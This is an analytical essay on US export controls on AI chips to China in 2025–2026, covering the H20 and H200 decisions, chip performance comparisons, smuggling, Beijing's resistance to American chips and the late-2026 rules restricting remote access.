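In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip exports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, which left companies unsure which parts still applied.

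By 2025 the main fight was over direct sales to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the October 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. Three months later the administration changed its mind and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

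Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave two reasons for the reversal. One was a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. The other was that the United States should sell China enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Only the second reason appeals to beating China, and Lutnick offered no evidence that a few years of sales would make those developers dependent on American technology.

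In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. The payment makes little sense whether one opposes or supports the sales. It doesn't reduce any help the H20 gives the Chinese army, and it discourages the sales that supporters say keep China dependent on American technology. Lawyers also questioned whether it was legal, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

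On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent cut, and that this would "keep America's lead in AI". Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) reported accusations that the decision endangered national security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met privately with Republican senators the week before. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wanted him to explain in public why Nvidia would favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed the same chips, according to Brown (2025).

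The Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case in January 2026. The government collected the 25 percent as a tariff. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips, and they had to enter the United States on their way to China, so the government could tax the import instead of the export. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

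### How to compare the chips

An AI chip's computing speed is the number of arithmetic operations it performs each second. Its memory bandwidth is how fast it can move data from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. American export rules mostly use "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies the speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, which is below the 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800.

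| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 2,368 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 | about 12,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | about 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 2,250 | 8.0 | about 36,000 |

Huawei's best chip of 2025 had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, and the H200 had nearly seven times. But TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of that than the Huawei chip and close to as much as the H200.

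Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is writing, because the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token. If those parameters take up 40 gigabytes and the chip is serving one user, an H20 can produce at most 100 tokens a second, an H200 120 and a 910C 80. A chip that serves many users at once can read the parameters once for all of them, which makes computing speed more important. However, it must also keep rereading each user's conversation, so bandwidth becomes the limit again when a model writes long chains of reasoning.

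Running a model is also part of training it in reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, because much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at problems. A chip that is poor at ordinary training can therefore still help a developer build a better reasoning model. The government had accepted some version of this point in April 2025, when its letter to Nvidia covered any chip that matched the H20's bandwidth.

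### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang's argument starts from software. Most AI programmers rely on CUDA, a programming platform that runs only on Nvidia's chips, and Huang says that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they will write for Huawei's chips, and their programs will make those chips more useful to customers everywhere else. (Half is roughly the share of leading researchers who took their first degree in China. The share working there was 28 percent in 2022, by the commission's figures.)

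Huang adds that sales to China, a market he put at $50 billion a year, pay for research in the United States. Finally, he says that a ban gives Huawei the Chinese market to itself, so Huawei earns the money and gains the experience to improve its chips, which it can later export.

Some evidence supports the software argument. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, run into persistent trouble and gone back to Nvidia's. Changing suppliers is evidently hard, so a developer who never has to change may stay for a long time. But the episode also supports the case against selling chips to China, because it shows how much a leading Chinese laboratory gained from having American ones.

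The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research is weak. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the company spent about $13 billion on research and development and about $34 billion buying back its own shares. With that much to spare, it was not going to cut research because it lost Chinese customers. When Nvidia gave up its H200 sales in November 2026, its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand for newer chips would keep overall revenue from suffering, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

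In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and he blamed cheaper Chinese energy and the spread of American state rules. Within hours Nvidia published a milder statement, in which he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America had to win by "winning developers worldwide". He gave no measurement to support either claim. His reasoning about energy also counts against his case for selling chips to China, because China needs chips to turn its spare electricity into AI.

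David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended a more limited policy of selling China older chips but not the newest ones, so that Huawei would not get the whole Chinese market and use it to grow large enough to compete abroad. Sacks judged the race by market share, and thought the United States would be winning if most of the world ran on American technology. Anthropic was mainly concerned with who had the most capable models, so some of their disagreement about chips was about what winning the race meant.

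Sacks's compromise can't take customers from Huawei without helping China. Chinese companies will choose an American chip over Huawei's only if it is better, cheaper or easier to get, and any of these advantages would leave them with more computing power than they would otherwise have had. Washington can limit this help by choosing an older chip, but the policy makes sense only if slowing Huawei over several years is worth more than the help China gets today.

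### The case against selling

Anthropic objected to the H20 decision on the day the Action Plan came out. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei could not produce enough chips of its own, so H20 sales would make up for China's "otherwise major shortage of AI chips". The bandwidth claim agrees with the published specifications. For the shortage, Anthropic relied on testimony by two of the administration's own officials, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's head of export controls.

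Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) had forecast that by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times as high as countries with the newest American ones. It tied this to a doubling of computing power every two years. A tenfold gap takes six to seven years to open at that pace, so the forecast applies to a country still using chips from about 2020. That was too pessimistic about China even then, because Chinese companies had legally bought large numbers of chips from Nvidia's 2022 generation.

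In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison shows how high Amodei thinks the stakes are, but it does not help anyone estimate them, because unlike nuclear weapons, which have one use, most AI chips in China are used to recommend videos, answer customers' questions or write software.

Members of both parties made similar arguments in Congress. *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), House committee testimony published by the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), set out to dispel "myths" that it said were leading policymakers down "a losing path". David Feith's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) called export controls important to preserving America's technological, economic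 and security advantages. The critics included former officials of the president, such as Feith, who had been senior director for technology on the National Security Council.

Late in 2025 Republican Senator Jim Banks backed the Gain AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. The bill was meant to keep sales to China from slowing anyone at home, since Chinese buyers would get only the scarce chips that Americans didn't want. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

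### How many chips Huawei can make

Much of the dispute depends on whether Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. If it can, each Nvidia chip that reaches China adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. If Huawei has chips left over, Nvidia takes some sales from it, as Sacks hoped.

Supply probably limited Huawei in 2025. Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 805,000. Some of the difference probably comes from parts that TSMC made for Huawei through an intermediary until this was stopped. Huawei could assemble those parts but not replace them. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Even the highest of these numbers is small next to Nvidia's output. Chris McGuire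 of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 AI chips together had about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and expected the share to fall to 2 percent by 2027.

Huawei is held back because its Chinese manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which a Dutch company makes, and because Huawei is short of the fast memory that gives a chip its bandwidth. More customers would not solve either problem quickly, but they might over five or ten years, because investors fund factories and memory plants when they expect buyers. Huang's argument about a protected market is therefore more plausible for the 2030s than for 2026. An effect that late matters little to anyone who expects AGI before the 2030s.

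Estimates also put the United States well ahead of China in computing power. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that about three quarters of the capacity in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15 percent was in China, a ratio of five to one. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips and sorted them by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company counted as Malaysian. The Institute for Progress calculated in December 2025 that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the United States would get more than 20 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Heavy sales of H200 chips to China could cut that to less than seven times.

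These ratios support Anthropic's view that compute is China's main shortage, and DeepSeek's founder had said much the same. They are a less reliable guide to the American lead in models. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models with a small fraction of the hardware, so it is hard to say how many weeks 100,000 more H200s would take off that lead.

### Smuggled and rented chips

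The arguments for and against selling chips to China both depend partly on how common smuggling is. If China can get the best chips illegally, export controls cost American companies money without denying China much. But if smuggling is rare, the controls work and legal sales undermine them.

Nvidia long maintained that chip smuggling was rare. Anthropic had written of smugglers who hid processors in false pregnancy bellies and packed graphics chips with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". Both cases were real, but they involved small numbers of ordinary components and are weak evidence about AI data centers. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips had been diverted. The next month Sacks argued that smuggling would be easy to spot, because the chips come in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons.

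The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. If most of those were Nvidia H100s, they had nearly as much computing power as all the AI chips Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. On the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

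In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. Banks and Warren then wrote to Lutnick to demand "immediate action", according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

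The senators were most interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspect it of diverting some of them to China. Huang testified that he learned of the investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the matter.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much they rent. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who says this may have happened in data centers outside China. If that is right, Chinese laboratories had access to much more compute than the count of chips inside China implies. The claim is unproven, and the outlet does not describe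 the signs.

### Beijing's answer

American officials argued for a year about whether to let China buy the chips, but paid less attention to whether China would let its companies buy them. In July 2025 Anthropic predicted that exports would "not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its quest for self-reliance", a forecast that has held up better than any other in the dispute.

At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the H20 reversal, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and asked whether the chip contained a hidden means of control. In August they began discouraging companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction insulting. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing had wanted its own chips for years. Still, it is among the more direct evidence that American talk about beating China changed what China did.

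Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter in which Washington restricted the chips to about $50 million in the quarter from August to October 2025, when sales were permitted again. That October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95 percent to zero. A few days after the H200 decision, Sacks acknowledged to Bloomberg that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

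The H200 did somewhat better, but in July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed them to approve the sales faster.

Beijing let in the first deliveries in August, case by case. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer had American permission for what was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. This was close to the worst outcome for Sacks and Huang's theory, because Chinese developers could use American chips abroad while Huawei kept much of its protected market at home.

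Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved them. If all ten approved companies had received 10,000, the revenue would come to $24,000 a chip, which is a realistic price. Including the 600,000 would bring the price below $4,000, which is unrealistically low, so either Nvidia had not yet counted the chips in Hong Kong as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

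If the 600,000 figure is right, the stockpile would have nearly four times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2025 output on Kessler's figure, and about the same amount on SemiAnalysis's. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but their government kept these chips from them. Kyle Chan had already taken Beijing's reluctance to let in H200s as a sign that it was not sprinting, and the stockpile supports his reading. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

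### Washington turns back

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule aimed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That equals about 760 H200s, or a little over a third of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

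The department also began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought diversion was unusually likely there. It made an exception for many American companies. All five countries had been in the middle group under the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had dropped as too hard on America's friends. The new requirement restored part of that rule for these five.

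Concerns about trade with China discouraged restrictions on chip sales throughout this period. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said that he understood both sides. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the new rule appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Chip decisions may thus depend on magnets, tariffs or the date of the next summit, even when officials explain them as part of the AI race.

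Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume, though Kress did not give a reason. Huang had resigned the week before over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but he was chief executive again when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened the hearing by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", and used this to argue for shutting off the supply of chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren agreed with him about chips, but she also wanted regulation to "rein in" AI development at home.

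In July, Banks had got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). By December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it and two related bills in the final version, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Together, the three bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, require tracking of chips sold abroad, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet voted on the package. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked why the company now supported him.

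### Predictions that events have not settled

Huang gave no date for his forecast that China would win, so it cannot yet be proved wrong. A year later, the United States still had the best models, but China had come closer by some measures. Anthropic forecast a tenfold gap in training costs in 2027. That gap looks unlikely for Chinese companies that can rent recent chips abroad, and somewhat more likely if the November rule stops them from doing so.

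Beijing blocked most of the chips, so there has been no clean test of the two central predictions, that sales would hold Huawei back and that they would narrow the American lead. The closest to a test came in 2024, when both governments allowed sales of the H20 and analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million of them in China. Huawei increased its output anyway, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had nearly caught up with OpenAI's o1. That fits Anthropic's fears better than Nvidia's promises. But DeepSeek trained V3 on older H800s rather than H20s, and Huawei might have grown faster without competition from Nvidia.

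An American ban and Beijing's preference for Chinese chips would now give Huawei almost the whole legal market in China, as Nvidia warned. If Huawei is exporting large numbers of competitive chips by 2028, Huang and Sacks will have been right about the danger, though Beijing's own policy will have been a major cause. If Huawei still can't meet demand inside China, the chip shortage that Anthropic described will have continued even after Huawei lost its main competitor.
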